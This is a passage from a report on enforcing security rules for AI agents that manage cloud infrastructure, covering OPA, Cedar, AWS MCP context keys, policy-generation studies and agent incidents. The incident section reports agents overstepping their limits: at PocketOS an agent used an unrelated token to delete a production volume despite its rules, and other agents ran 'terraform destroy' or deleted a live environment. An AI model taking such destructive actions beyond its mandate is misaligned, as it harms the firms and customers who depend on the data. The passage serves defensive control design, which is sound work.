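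Red Hat's *Eliminating the ‘Rego tax’* (2026) describes a prototype that gives the model less freedom. An assistant based on Claude Code checks a live Kubernetes cluster against more than 30 recommended practices and reports violations. For each violation an engineer wants to address, the assistant selects a Rego template that people have written and tested, and fills in the namespaces and object types. Gatekeeper then runs the rule in a trial mode that logs violations without blocking them.

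This avoids most errors in the Rego itself, but the model still determines where the rule applies. The prototype limits a rule to the namespaces where it found violations. If containers run as root only in the development and staging namespaces, the generated rule covers only those two and would not stop an agent from later starting a root container in production. For an invariant, the firm should apply the rule everywhere and write down the exceptions. Red Hat gives no figures on how often the generated rules were right.

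The assistant also works with the engineer's own cluster credentials. An assistant that only drafts rules doesn't need to change the cluster, so the firm should give it a separate read-only account.

### Tests for a generated rule

Red Hat recommends testing each generated rule on known-good and known-bad examples, running it in trial mode for one to two weeks, and having a security engineer review it. The known-bad examples matter most for an invariant, because a rule that blocks nothing passes every known-good test and engineers are unlikely to complain about it.

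People make these mistakes too. The Kubernetes design document contains a short version of the policy against privileged containers that checks only the ordinary containers and doesn't test whether the security section exists. Three test pods would be enough to find both faults:

| Test pod | Correct decision | Decision of the short version |
|---|---|---|
| One privileged container | Refuse | Refuse |
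| One container with no security settings | Accept | Refuse, because the missing field causes an error |
| An ordinary container marked "not privileged" and a privileged init container | Refuse | Accept |

A firm needs a known-bad example for every way it can think of to reach the forbidden result. For the port rule, these include a wide port range, the "all traffic" protocol, the older Terraform resource type and a value that is unknown until Terraform applies the plan. The firm should also test the rule on a real plan from its own pipeline, because a hand-written example may have the wrong structure. An engineer can check that the tests depend on the rule by deleting it and confirming that they fail.

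The model that wrote a rule shouldn't be the only author of the rule's tests. If it misunderstood the sentence it was turning into code, it will probably make the same mistake in both. The security team can write the known-bad examples from that sentence before anyone generates the rule, and keep them where the agent can't edit them.

Trial mode shows which harmless changes a rule would block, but it doesn't log violations that the rule misses. If the log is empty after two weeks, the rule may be accurate or it may never match anything. The security team can find out which by submitting a harmless test change that breaks the rule and checking whether it appears in the log.

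When a generated rule replaces an older one, the firm should also check what the new rule permits that the old one refused. It can test the new rule against every change the old one has blocked. For AWS access policies, Zelkova can find the differences, and the security team can review each one before approving the new rule.

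## Should an agent face the same rules as a person, or stricter ones?

The hypothetical firm's SCP protects the audit trail from both engineers and agents, and AWS doesn't have to identify which of them sent a request. The main advantage of a common rule is that the firm can't leave a gap by failing to recognise an agent.

But a rule that covers both people and agents has to allow the work that people do. Engineers sometimes need to delete old files from a bucket, so the firm can't forbid deletion outright, and an agent with an engineer's role can delete files too. AWS, in a post on how agents reach its services, argues that such broad roles depend on the judgement of the people who hold them. A developer can recognise production data and stop, but an agent might mistake the data for temporary files. An agent might also connect to a tool that someone has tampered with, which then misuses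 the agent's credentials. People make some of these mistakes too, but an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds, before anyone notices the first mistake.

A rule that applies only to agents can block deletions without slowing engineers down. However, the firm must be able to tell reliably when an agent sent a request, because an unrecognised agent gets a person's wider permissions. The firm should therefore use common rules for changes it would accept from nobody, such as making the customer-data bucket public, and add agent-only rules for actions it accepts only from people. AWS takes a similar position in general terms, describing AI-specific controls as additions to foundational security rather than replacements for it.

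### How AWS labels requests from its MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI agents to find and use tools. An agent first requests a list of tools, and the inputs each one needs, from an MCP server. It then sends a tool's name and input values, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers. The main one, the AWS MCP Server, became generally available in May (AWS, 2026). A single tool on this server can call any AWS API, and AWS says there are more than 15,000 of them.

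The agent signs its request with the credentials of an AWS role. The MCP server verifies the signature, adds two context keys and forwards the request to a service such as S3. A context key is a fact about a request that a policy can test. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any request that comes through one of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. The service then evaluates the request against the usual policies, which may refer to either key. Callers can't forge the keys, because AWS adds them itself.

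The firm could use the first key in an SCP that denies deletion by this route:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyDeleteViaMCP",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "s3:DeleteObject",
      "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
      "s3:DeleteBucket"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
    }
  }]
}
```

AWS publishes a similar statement in an ordinary permission policy, and its example SCP denies every action that comes through an MCP server. The firm's version applies the narrower rule to all its member accounts and adds `DeleteObjectVersion`, which covers buckets that keep older versions of their files.

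Suppose an engineer and an agent use the same role, which allows every S3 action. When the agent asks the MCP server to delete a file, the key is true, so the deny applies and S3 refuses the request. When the engineer deletes the file in the web console, the request doesn't contain the key, so the condition is false and the engineer's permissions decide the outcome.

A small change in the condition can reverse the treatment of a missing key. AWS's guide to permissions for its MCP servers has a second example, which concerns EKS, the managed Kubernetes service. It is meant to keep agents from managing EKS through any MCP server except the one for EKS, and its deny statement contains this test:

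```json
"StringNotEquals": {
  "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
}
```

AWS treats a "not equals" test as true when the key is missing, so the statement as printed also denies EKS to engineers who don't use an MCP server. The version in AWS's post on agent access also requires `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to be true, so it doesn't affect engineers' direct requests. A firm should test any agent-only rule with requests from both a person and an agent.

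The keys identify only requests that reach AWS by a particular route. If an agent can call AWS another way, those requests don't contain the keys, and the deletion rule doesn't apply to them. AWS acknowledges this and recommends relying on narrow roles and on SCPs that don't test for the key, since these apply to every route. It also suggests removing general-purpose tools from agents that need only MCP servers. The deletion rule is a useful extra layer, but to guarantee that no agent ever deletes customer records, the agents' roles must lack permission to delete them.

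A firm can also run its own MCP server, but AWS doesn't add the keys to that server's requests. The server has to attach a tag, such as "AccessType: AI", when it obtains temporary credentials, and the firm's policies can test for that tag. The firm then has to trust that nobody has changed the server's code.

AWS classifies the calls that its MCP servers forward as "data events", which an audit trail records only if the firm has turned on that kind of logging. Otherwise, even if the firm's SCP keeps the trail running, the trail could contain no record of what the agent did through the server.

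### An identity for the agent

Developers who install an AI assistant on their own computers usually choose its credentials, and many pick a role they already have. The logs then show the same role for the developer and the assistant. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out this arrangement in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*.

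Thakker would give every agent its own identity. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it acts under that identity alone, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An infrastructure agent usually does a task for one person, so each request should also carry that person's identity. The agent can then do only what both of them may do:

```text
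allowed = (agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions) − denied actions
```

This would have prevented the hypothetical firm's first accident. The agent had permission to make the bucket public, but the employee who wanted the partner to be able to download a report presumably didn't, so requiring both to have it would have blocked the change. AWS checks the permissions of the role that signs a request, so a gateway in front of AWS has to compare the two sets of permissions or issue credentials that already reflect both.

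The combination adds little protection when the requester is an administrator, because the agent's own permissions then set the limit. The agent's permissions should therefore be narrow in any case. AWS recommends giving agents separate roles, labelled so that a security team can list them, and putting a "permission boundary" on each one. A permission boundary caps a single role as an SCP caps an account. A boundary on a developer's own role would also restrict the developer, which is another reason to keep the roles separate.

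A firm that writes its own agent software can narrow the permissions further for each task. Before the agent uses a reporting tool, for example, the software can request temporary credentials that allow only reading, even if the agent's role also allows changes. This restriction works only if the model can't bypass it by using the full role directly.

### Permission to propose and permission to apply

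Thakker would also separate proposing a change from applying it. An infrastructure agent may write the change and run the Terraform plan, but the change then goes through the same review and pipeline as a person's. In the hypothetical firm, the agent's role could read the accounts' settings and submit edits on its own branch of the code, but only the pipeline's role could change anything in AWS. If the firm applies this rule to engineers too, it can limit agents strictly without having to tell them apart from people.

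The pipeline must apply exactly what the reviewer approved. After approval, an agent might correct a mistake in the file, and the correction might open a port. One safeguard is a hash of the plan, which changes if anyone alters the plan.

InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* presents a design that uses such a hash. The agent sends a gateway the plan's location, its hash and the environment it affects. The gateway checks the format and asks OPA for a decision. The Rego rule refuses by default and approves only if four conditions are true:

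- the agent may work in that environment
- the hash is on a list of registered plans
- the file's name doesn't end in "-destroy.plan"
- it is a weekday between 9:00 and 17:00

If OPA approves, the gateway queues the job, and a short-lived program called a runner carries it out. The agent never holds the infrastructure credentials.

The code in the InfoQ article is meant to illustrate the design, not to run in production, and a firm would need to close several gaps before using it. OPA checks the hash, but the runner applies whatever is in the infrastructure folder, which may no longer match the approved plan. The third condition checks only the file's name, so a plan with an ordinary name can still delete servers. The article also gives the permitted hours in UTC, while the code uses New York time. The firm should have the runner apply the approved plan file, and have OPA read the changes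 in the plan, as its rule for remote administration ports does.

### Checks on each tool call

InfoQ's gateway checks an agent's tool calls before any request reaches AWS or a Kubernetes cluster. A policy engine there can use the tool, its inputs, the agent's identity, the person the agent is working for and the agent's earlier actions in the session. It could stop the agent from contacting an outside network after reading customer records, which an SCP can't do. It can also cover tools that never call a cloud API, such as one that sends email.

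A gateway check covers only calls that go through the gateway, and a tool's name may reveal little about its effects. A tool called "tidy_storage" might delete temporary files or the firm's only backup. A check at the cloud or cluster API receives the actual operation, whether a person or an agent requests it. The API is therefore the better place for invariants, and the gateway suits the stricter rules that apply only to agents.

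OPA can make these decisions, and so can Cedar, the policy language AWS uses for applications. A Cedar policy consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules. They combine like the allows and denies in AWS's permission policies, so Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. The hypothetical firm could separate proposing from applying with one rule:

```text
permit (
  principal == Agent::"infrastructure",
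  action == Action::"propose_change",
  resource
);
```

The agent can call the tool that proposes a change, but if it calls `apply_change`, Cedar refuses the request because no rule permits it.

AWS offers such a gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The gateway applies Cedar rules to every tool call, outside the model's reasoning, and refuses calls by default. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that language models don't reliably distinguish commands from data. Like NVIDIA, AWS therefore advises customers to treat the model as untrusted.

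### Refusing by default

In September 2026, AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommended refusal by default for agents' tools in general. The recommendation appears in a SANS e-book on cloud security, in a chapter by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS security specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they write that "The model is never the control" and call default denial of tool calls the most critical design pattern for securing agents. They name Cedar and OPA as ways to implement it.

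A default denial takes effect immediately, whereas monitoring first needs a record of normal behaviour. The guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, and the riskiest agents are already running during that month. But a list of permitted tools excludes almost nothing in AWS if it includes the AWS tool that can call any API. The firm also has to restrict that tool's inputs or replace it with several narrower tools.

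The paper proposes sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact actions proceed unattended when confidence is high. If the model produces the confidence score, it helps determine whether anyone reviews its work, which conflicts with the principle that the model is never the control. The firm could instead classify tools as high or low impact in advance.

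AWS's *Agentic security*, a summary of the chapter, adds that each agent needs its own identity and temporary credentials that cover only its work. Neither account reports a trial comparing these measures with others, so the argument for them is based on reasoning about how agents fail.

### Turning written instructions into Cedar rules

Refusal by default requires someone to write down everything an agent may do, and many firms have so far done so only in ordinary-language instructions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Sondera, tests whether a language model can translate such instructions into Cedar.

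A program first builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The schema lists the tools that exist and the inputs they take. A model, Gemini 3 Pro, then receives the schema, the agent's instructions and any written policies, and drafts a set of Cedar rules. Two critics examine the draft:

- The "hard critic" is ordinary software. It checks that the rules are valid Cedar and fit the schema, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It returns any errors to the model, which has up to three more attempts.
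- The "soft critic" is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It judges whether the rules match the meaning of the instructions, and a second pass reviews that judgement.

Only the hard critic's checks are formal verification. The soft critic's judgment could be wrong in the same way as the draft.

The Sondera researchers tested the rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one that Hong and colleagues had written with a language model's help for an earlier study. It contains 88 rules, of which Hong and colleagues had coded 23 by hand. The Sondera researchers replayed recordings of earlier runs, rather than running any agents themselves, and counted the runs in which Cedar would have blocked at least one action. In the adversarial runs, the prompts were designed to make the agent violate the policy.

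| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs blocked | Blocked among runs that tried to write to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | MCP tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | MCP tools and the 23 hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Plain web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | MCP tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
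| Adversarial | MCP tools and the 23 hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

The researchers attribute the high figures to the Cedar rules' broader coverage, which still found violations after the 23 hand-coded rules had run. But not all of the Cedar rules came from the translation system. To make the comparison fair, they had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, copy further restrictions from the code of Hong and colleagues' server.

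The figures also don't show how many of the blocks were correct. A rule that refused every write would score 100% in the last column. On ordinary tasks with MCP tools, Cedar blocked 79 of the 84 runs that tried to write, which would make the agent nearly useless for that work unless it could respond to the refusals. One of the two rules that blocked most often, 416 times each, requires the user to confirm the exact change first. Because the runs were recorded, the agent couldn't ask for confirmation and try again, as a live agent could have.

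Some of Cedar's rules apply to reading, so it can block a run that never tries to write. With MCP tools, Cedar blocked 173 ordinary runs, and only 79 of them included a write, so the other 94 must have only read records. The paper's explanation of its results is partly wrong because it states that Cedar can't block such runs.

### Does a consistent rule capture the instruction?

One sentence in the medical policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The corresponding Cedar rule blocks any request for more than 50 results. The rule is valid, fits the schema and has an effect, so it can pass all the formal checks. But an agent that needs one test result can still retrieve 50, and an agent that needs 60 can't get them in one request. Comments in the published rules describe the threshold as a heuristic.

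According to a comment on another rule, an earlier version mistakenly blocked an agent from marking an order as urgent even when the user had asked for that, which the policy allows. The formal checks can't detect such an error because they compare the rules with Cedar's grammar, the schema and one another, but not with the policy's English wording.

Some errors could also arise outside Cedar. One rule allows a prescription only after the user has confirmed that allergies were checked. Cedar doesn't read the conversation, so a separate program searches the user's messages for words such as "checked", "verified" or "none" and reports the result. If a user wrote "none" about something else, the program might report a confirmation the user never gave, and Cedar would correctly apply the rule to false information.

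Instructions that produce no rule may matter even more. The researchers left out those that need judgement, such as an instruction not to fill in missing details by guessing. Their base policy permits every action, and the other rules only forbid particular ones:

```text
permit (principal, action, resource);
```

The agent can therefore do anything the translation missed, which is the opposite of denying by default, as SANS and AWS recommend. The paper calls its enforcement "fail-closed", but this refers to errors in the policy engine, not gaps in the rules.

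A solver such as Zelkova can prove that two formal policies permit the same requests, but it can't compare a policy with an English sentence. Somebody has to judge whether the translation is right, using known-bad examples like those for a generated Rego rule. The comments in the Sondera rules also list many of the instructions the rules omit, with the reason for each. A firm should require such a list for its own agents, so that it can cover the missing instructions another way or withhold the tools they concern.

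## What do experiments and incidents show?

The case for security invariants has so far rested mainly on how the mechanisms work. Two published experiments test the narrower question of whether a model writes better infrastructure code when a scanner or policy engine reports its mistakes. Incidents at companies show what can happen when an agent has permission to make a harmful change and no rule blocks it.

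### Repairing 70 faulty files

For *IaC-Guard-V*, published in September 2026, the independent researcher Lokesh Chauhan collected 70 misconfigured files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. Each file breaks a different rule in Checkov, an open-source scanner for infrastructure code. The files come from Checkov's test suite, which contains short examples that should trigger each rule. Missing encryption is the most common fault in the suite's Terraform files and among the easiest to fix, so Chauhan included proportionally more of the rarer faults, such as public exposure.

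Three models tried to repair every file: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Each model used three methods, which makes 630 runs:

- With a plain prompt, the model received the file and a request to fix the security misconfiguration, but no hint about which setting was wrong.
- With a structured prompt, it also received the rule's description and the affected resource, and had to return its answer in a fixed format.
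- In the loop, the model started with the structured prompt. If its repair failed, it received Checkov's report and could try again, up to twice.

A repair counted as verified if it passed three tests. Checkov had to be able to read the file, it had to stop reporting the original fault, and it could not report any rule that the original file had obeyed. Chauhan also measured how much of the file each repair changed, but a large rewrite didn't count as a failure. The table shows the percentage of verified repairs:

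| Model | Terraform, plain | Terraform, structured | Terraform, loop | Kubernetes, plain | Kubernetes, structured | Kubernetes, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 34 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 32 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 | 42 | 70 | 45 | 95 | 100 |

Checkov could read every one of the Terraform repairs, including the many that left the fault in place. A failed repair can also look like an improvement, like the one that removed a machine's public address instead of encrypting its disk. Sonnet wrote it:

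```hcl
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  instance_type               = "t2.micro"
  associate_public_ip_address = false    # previously true
  # still missing: root_block_device { encrypted = true }
}
```

A hurried reviewer might approve removing a public address because that usually makes a machine safer, but the change would also cut off any machine that needed the address. In the loop, the model received Checkov's report and added the encryption on its second attempt.

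The feedback loop helped most with public exposure, where the verified share across the three models rose from 17% with a plain prompt to 94% in the loop. For insecure default settings, it rose only from 33% to 47%. Nearly all the gains came by the second attempt. Opus, for example, repaired 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and one on its third. Sonnet did worse in the loop on three files, which it had repaired with the plain prompt.

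### What the repair scores leave out

Part of the loop's advantage may come from how the tests work. The plain prompt did not specify which fault to fix. The structured prompt named one resource, but the test checked the whole file for the same fault, so a model could repair the named resource correctly and still fail. Chauhan gives the structured prompt's narrow focus as one reason structured prompts did worse than plain ones on Terraform. Some of the 28 files that Opus repaired on its second attempt may have passed simply because Checkov's report identified the other resources that needed fixing.

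The test for new faults compares lists of rule names, so it misses a second violation of a rule that the file already broke. A model could also pass by deleting the faulty resource, as long as Checkov could still read the file. None of the tests ran Terraform, so a verified repair might not deploy.

Despite these limits, one result is useful to firms. In the loop, Sonnet cleared the original warning in 38 of the 50 Terraform files, but four of those repairs made the file fail a check it had previously passed. A pipeline that reran only the check that originally failed would have accepted all 38.

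Chauhan says infrastructure repairs are hard to verify partly because scanners disagree. But he used only Checkov, so the study doesn't show how often they disagree. Checkov also both provided the feedback and graded the repairs, so any flaw it couldn't detect would have gone unnoticed. He suggests adding two other scanners, KICS and Terrascan. A firm could similarly keep one scanner out of the agent's loop and use it only for the final check.

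His broadest conclusion is that verification matters more than the model's ability, because Maverick with the loop (70%) beat Opus with a plain prompt (46%) at about a twelfth of the cost per repair. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Maverick was already slightly ahead of Opus when both used plain prompts, and Opus led by 22 points when both used the loop. The figures support checking every model's work, whatever its price.

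### Policy feedback while a model writes

*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, October 2025) presents MACOG, a system that applies policies earlier, while a model is still writing new infrastructure. MACOG divides the work among eight agents. One plans the resources, another writes the Terraform code, and others check its syntax, its cost and whether it deploys in a test environment. The "Security Prover" runs OPA rules and scanners to check things such as encryption and excessive permissions. When a rule fails, the Security Prover returns a structured record of the violation, which the system turns into a small edit to the code.

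The researchers tested GPT-5 on IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 infrastructure tasks described in ordinary language. They report that it scored 12.53 out of 100 when it saw only a few worked examples, 35.83 when it could retry after reading error messages in plain English, 54.90 when given similar tasks that had already been solved, and 74.02 with MACOG.

These baselines differ from MACOG in many ways, so removing only the Security Prover is a better test of policy feedback. This lowered GPT-5's score from 74.02 to 61.45. Removing the trial deployments lowered it more, to 56.93.

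Nobody should rely on any of these figures until someone reproduces them, because the caption of the table that compares the models describes its MACOG column as "placeholder values", and Khan and colleagues don't explain the label. The 74.02 appears in that column and again as the starting point for the removal test. GPT-5's baseline score of 12.53 is also oddly low. It is below the 19% that the researchers cite for GPT-4, an older model, on its first try at the same benchmark.

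Even if the numbers are right, they measure task success, meaning whether a configuration passes the benchmark's own checks. A higher score could reflect fewer security holes, fewer missing fields or both. The researchers say that without MACOG, Gemini 2.5 Pro often left firewall rules too open and sometimes omitted encryption, but they don't report how many of these faults occurred.

### PocketOS and a delay that covered one route

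PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and found a token for Railway's API in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, leaving him with a three-month-old copy.

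Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the token and the request but says that the backups only appeared to be gone and that Railway recovered all the data. Leib (2026) reported on 30 April, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane had confirmed the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his post, although his customers had spent a Saturday serving renters without their booking records.

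When asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted one of its written safety rules, which was against destructive "git commands". Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover storage volumes. The agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, since a model can write a plausible confession to almost anything.

The invariant "no request destroys a production volume until 48 hours have passed" would have refused the immediate deletion. Railway already enforced this delay in its web dashboard, but not in its API. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, apparently through the same API call. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. This is a failure of complete mediation. The agent didn't have to look for a way around the delay, because it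 used the API, as agents normally do.

PocketOS couldn't have added the deletion delay itself, because the only two policies Railway let administrators set across a workspace concerned public network access. Railway had to add the delay to its API, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May. The delay disrupts very little ordinary work, because deletions still go through two days later.

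A second invariant, "no credential within reach of staging can change production", would also have blocked the request. It would have to be enforced through the token's permissions. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab points out that customers could restrict a token to one project and one environment, and that PocketOS had the widest kind. Crane's complaint about operations still holds. He had created the token to manage web domains, and a narrower token for the production environment could presumably have deleted the volume as well. The rule is meant to stop engineers from using one token for everything, so it would inconvenience those who do.

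### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Two months earlier, on 26 February, an agent destroyed the live course platform of DataTalks.Club. Its operator, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He had moved to a new computer without Terraform's state file, which records the resources that Terraform manages. Terraform therefore began to create everything again, as if nothing existed. Grigorev stopped it and asked his agent, Claude Code, to delete the duplicates.

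Grigorev then gave the agent an archive from his old computer, intending it only for comparison. The archive contained the real state file. The agent loaded that file and ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource in the state. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its network and all the snapshots Grigorev could see. AWS found another snapshot and restored it 24 hours later.

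Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he doesn't blame the agent either. The agent had advised him to keep his new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent choose `terraform destroy` and let it continue, because deleting Terraform's resources with Terraform seemed logical. His approval was no safeguard, because he gave it without seeing which resources the command would delete.

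The invariant in this case is that nobody can delete the production database while its deletion protection is on, and that the agent can't turn the protection off. The first half is an AWS setting that Grigorev enabled after the accident. AWS enforces it inside the database service, so it works whichever state file Terraform has loaded. A rule in a deployment pipeline would not have helped, because the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's computer.

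The second half requires limiting the agent's role, which would block some ordinary work. AWS uses the same API call to turn off deletion protection and to resize a database, so an agent without permission for that call can't resize one either. Deletion protection also stops Terraform from replacing a production database with a new one, but an engineer would want to review that change anyway, and test databases can stay unprotected.

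Grigorev no longer lets agents run any commands, and he reviews and applies every plan himself. This can work for one person with one platform but might be too slow for a large firm. His other safeguard, which is easier to copy, is a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a query on it. A rule on deleting old backups needs this kind of trial restore.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

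The third incident happened inside Amazon in December 2025, and the accounts conflict. According to Reuters, the Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon blames a misconfigured role and argues that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to defend it, but the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and neither account includes a log that outsiders could check.

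The rule "no single identity can delete a production environment" would have blocked the deletion under either account of the incident, provided that it was enforced where AWS checks permissions for that environment. If the Financial Times is correct, one set of credentials could delete a live environment without anyone else's approval. Amazon's explanation is also essentially that a role had the wrong permissions.

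Amazon afterwards required peer review for production access. The rule covers far more than deletions, but it can delay urgent repairs, so it needs an emergency route. Requiring a second approval only for deletions would interrupt less work but miss other harmful changes.

All three incidents were deletions, which probably reflects which accidents get reported more than what agents do. Users notice within minutes when a database disappears, whereas a bucket can stay public for months before anyone finds it. Companies also have little reason to publish the changes their rules blocked. Once an accident has happened, it is easy to write the rule that would have stopped it. The incidents show where checks were missing, but not how many accidents a firm would have prevented by writing its rules in advance.

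### What firms report about their own checks

A survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products, suggests that missing checks are common. According to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, nearly three-quarters of the organisations surveyed let agents modify code, pipeline settings or production environments. The figure combines three different permissions, so the share that lets agents change production directly could be much lower.

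On average, the organisations enforced fewer than three of the eight pre-deployment security checks in the survey, though the average doesn't show which ones. Only 37% enforced manual security reviews.

The survey also found that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens, and that 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. This also limits the evidence on incidents, because a firm that can't tell an agent's changes from a person's can't count the accidents its agents cause.

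These figures deserve less weight than a count of real configurations would. Palo Alto Networks benefits if firms believe they are badly protected, and the article omits the number of respondents and how the company chose them.

### Scanner findings and prevented losses

*IaC-Guard-V* counts warnings that a scanner no longer reports, and Khan and colleagues count completed tasks. A firm wants to know how many security losses it would avoid, but these counts measure that no better than a compliance score does.

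Neither study gave an agent a live system and compared what happened with and without enforced rules. He and Yu's test of OPA comes closer because it measured how many unsafe changes the rules blocked, which was about two-thirds. But He and Yu generated the changes from templates, so the test had no agent that could try another route after being blocked, as the one at PocketOS might have done.

A direct comparison would give two groups of agents the same tasks in identical copies of a firm's cloud accounts. One group would face enforced invariants, while the other would have the same rules only in its prompt. Researchers would count the harmful changes that took effect and the legitimate tasks each group failed to finish. Some agents would need instructions to cause damage, so that the trial covers hostile agents as well as careless ones.

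Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that agents without enforced rules cause one serious loss in every 10,000 changes. If each group made only 1,000 changes, the unprotected group would have about a 90% chance of no serious loss, in which case the two groups would look equally safe. Researchers can get a result sooner by choosing tasks likely to lead an agent to try a harmful shortcut, such as freeing space on a full disk by deleting an old backup. That would show how often the rules stop a harmful change once an agent attempts it, but not how often agents attempt one in normal work.
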